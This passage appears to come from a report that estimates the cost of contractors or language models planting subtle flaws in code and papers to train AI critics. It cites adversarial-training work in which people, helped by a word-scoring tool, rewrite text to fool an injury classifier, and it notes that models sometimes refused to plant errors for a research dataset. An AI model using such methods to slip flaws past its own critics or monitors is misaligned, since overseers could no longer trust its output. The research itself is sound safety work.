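By this budget, 7,300 tampered code answers would take 18,250 hours and cost about $1.1 million. If each contractor worked 16 hours a week, the minimum Cohere asks for, the developer would need 44 people to finish in six months or 88 to finish in three. A developer who wants only a test set can skip comparing critiques, which lowers the cost of each code answer from $150 to $100.

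### What drives the cost

The acceptance rate matters most for code, because it multiplies the cost of every step. Halving the editing time would save $10 per accepted answer and halving the comparison time would save $25, while halving the acceptance rate would add $150.

The rate falls quickly as critics improve, but the developer can reduce the loss by changing the order of the work. Suppose running the critic and reading its critiques takes five of the 15 minutes for checking, and a second reader takes the other ten. A contractor who tests each bug right after planting it loses only 15 minutes when it fails, and can try another in the same answer. They write the flaw record and compare critiques only after a bug passes. At $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute, the cost is then 60 + 15/a dollars.

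| Chance that one critique catches the bug | Bugs that pass | Cost if contractors repeat every step | Cost if they repeat only the edit and the critic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.8% | $154 | $91 |
| 90% | 27.1% | $277 | $115 |
| 99% | 3.0% | $2,525 | $565 |

The last column is optimistic. It is correct only if the second reader never rejects a bug and a contractor can keep thinking of new bugs for the same program. Finding enough new bugs may be impossible in a one-page program if only 3% of them pass.

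Longer programs also take longer to check. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a test of coding agents, three professionals reviewed an automatic judge's verdicts on the agents' work, comparing each with the original problem, a correct solution and the program's output. Each verdict took them an hour on average. If checking a planted bug took an hour instead of 15 minutes, the cost in the original budget would rise from $150 to $240.

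The budget also leaves out fixed costs, such as training contractors. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), whose annotators corrected descriptions of videos, initial training cost more than any other item, including the annotation itself. If a developer pays 20 contractors $60 an hour for ten hours of training, the $12,000 total adds $40 to the cost of each example in a collection of 300, but less than $2 in a collection of 7,300. Small collections therefore cost more per example, which is a reason to keep the same contractors for several projects.

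In the video project, annotators lost a bonus if a reviewer had to fix their mistakes. Reviewers earned $15 for a set of videos in which the annotator had done well and up to $35 for one with many mistakes, but paid a penalty if their own corrections were wrong. A reviewer who is paid the same for every planted flaw earns the most by approving them all quickly. Paying more for justified rejections removes that incentive, though it makes rejected flaws even more expensive.

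### Tools for the people who plant flaws

The best figures on how much software can speed up this kind of work come from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect whether the last sentence of a short passage of fiction introduced an injury. Contractors then rewrote passages so that somebody still got hurt but the classifier gave a low score. Hiding an injury from a classifier is similar to hiding an error from a critic, because in both cases contractors edit a text, test it on a model and try again.

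Some contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements in order of how far they would lower the score. The researchers measured the average time per successful example before and after training the classifier on earlier successes.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool | Time saved |
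|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on contractors' examples | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 35% |
| After training on contractors' examples | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 41% |

The 44-minute figure has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The tool clearly helped, and contractors found the work much more frustrating without it. But even with the tool, they took longer to fool the better classifier than they had taken to fool the original one without the tool.

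The examples also became less useful as they became harder to find. Against the trained classifier, contractors tended to submit borderline cases. In one sample of ten, the most blatant only implied that a character's father had died earlier. Researchers using the same tool found clearer injuries, so part of the problem was how contractors searched. Hard examples also took more work to verify. Two people labelled each one, and they disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages. They confirmed an injury in 84% of the final 1,584 rewrites.

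A tool for planting bugs could run the critic and the tests automatically after every edit. If it cut the 15 minutes spent editing and testing by 40%, the cost of an accepted bug would fall from $115 to $93 with a critic that catches 90% of bugs, and from $565 to $363 with one that catches 99%. A tool that suggests edits is riskier, because suggestions chosen to fool one critic may lead contractors to exploit that critic's quirks.

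Ziegler and colleagues could not report what the work cost. They hired through a third party and did not know the contractors' hourly pay.

### Letting a model plant the flaws

McAleese and colleagues call training models to do the tampering "a natural next step". They expected the resulting code to be closer to what the assistant normally writes. A model is also much cheaper per attempt, but many attempts fail, and somebody still has to check the rest.

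*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) shows how many attempts it can take to plant a usable error. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, planted errors in 623 human-written machine-learning papers. Each model listed a paper's main claims and changed the text to undermine one claim at a time. It then removed errors it judged invalid or too easy, and errors it could find in the altered paper without being told where they were. Software discarded edits it could not match to the original text, as well as papers that no longer compiled.

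| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| Left after the model removed invalid errors | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| Left after all filters | 468 (5%) | 1,287 (32%) |
| Judged valid by people, in a sample | 57 of 59 | 53 of 59 |

Xi and colleagues describe the filtering as "very costly" but give no dollar amount. The code budget above still allows a rough comparison. Suppose a model plants the bugs, writes the records and filters out the easy ones at no cost. A contractor still has to read each answer (15 minutes) and check the flaw (10 minutes). If 90% of the flaws are valid, that takes 28 minutes per valid flaw, and comparing critiques adds 25. The total is 53 minutes, or $53, compared with $91 to $565 when a person plants the bug. Using a model therefore saves a modest amount when the critic is weak and a large amount when it is strong, because the model's failed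 attempts use computing time instead of paid working time.

The models checked their own work poorly. They rejected fewer than 1% of the errors as invalid, but people who checked a sample of the surviving errors rejected 3% of GPT-5's and 10% of Gemini's. The later filters may have raised the share of invalid errors, since a harmless edit is hard for any model to find and so is more likely to pass. If the sample is typical, about 55 of the 713 errors in the published collection are invalid.

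Much of the saving depends on whether people check every flaw or only a sample. Checking 300 flaws at 25 minutes each costs $7,500, or about a dollar per flaw in a collection of 7,300. But at these error rates, the sample would contain roughly 10 to 30 bad flaws, and the developer would have to check the remaining flaws or accept the bad ones among them. Results should be better for code with a good test for each bug, because the test can filter out harmless edits without human review.

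Neither people nor models produce a varied set of flaws without direction. The BUMP workers who could choose any error planted only one coreference error in 196 edits. The models in *FLAWS* tended to make superficial or stylistic mistakes until the researchers rewrote the instructions, and they sometimes refused to falsify a paper. When Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to fool their classifier in 2022, its examples were too similar, though the team did not study the problem closely. A developer can ask either contractors or models for neglected types of flaw, but a model can produce a new batch the same day.

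A mixed approach is to have people invent flaws and models vary them. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, paraphrase contractors' handwritten passages, and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as free of injury. This produced 12,514 more training examples from 1,492. But people found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 46% of the handwritten passages, so each confirmed injury required nearly five labels. A current model would paraphrase more reliably, but the cost would still shift from writing to checking, and the variations would share the original contractor's idea.

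For code, it now makes sense to have models plant most of the bugs, each with a test, and to pay people mainly to check them. Contractors are worth their higher price for types of flaw that models rarely plant, and for flaws in prose that no test can verify.

### Who still pays people to do it

There is very little public evidence that laboratories or their suppliers paid people to plant flaws for training critics in 2025 or 2026. The work they disclose is mostly writing, rating and looking for errors.

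AITraining.jobs listed 4,968 open roles in early December 2026 and sorted them into 12 kinds of work, including coding, writing and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). Planting errors is not one of the 12. Mindrift's *AI coding projects. Review & improve AI-generated code* offers between $32 and more than $90 an hour for spotting subtle bugs in AI-written code, among other tasks. The closest match is LinkedIn's *Software Engineering AI Trainer, $100/hour* (2026), a role in which engineers design and review realistic programming tasks, including fixing bugs. They may well plant the bugs themselves, though the listing doesn't include that in the job description, and the tasks would more likely be used to train or test a model that writes code than a critic.

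Developers also pay specialists to label natural flaws. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematical proofs, the supplier Turing had mathematicians mark each step of model-written solutions as right or wrong. The work took more than 500 hours, with three rounds of review after the first annotation. Labelling natural flaws avoids the difference between planted and natural ones, but the annotators have to find every error themselves.

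Contractors may still be planting flaws on projects that nobody discusses in public. The 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes work for Mercor, a supplier that says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. One contractor wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Her managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training or why. The project stopped without warning two days after she started. Workers told so little could not say whether their edits would train a critic, and most of those in the article asked for pseudonyms for fear of retaliation.
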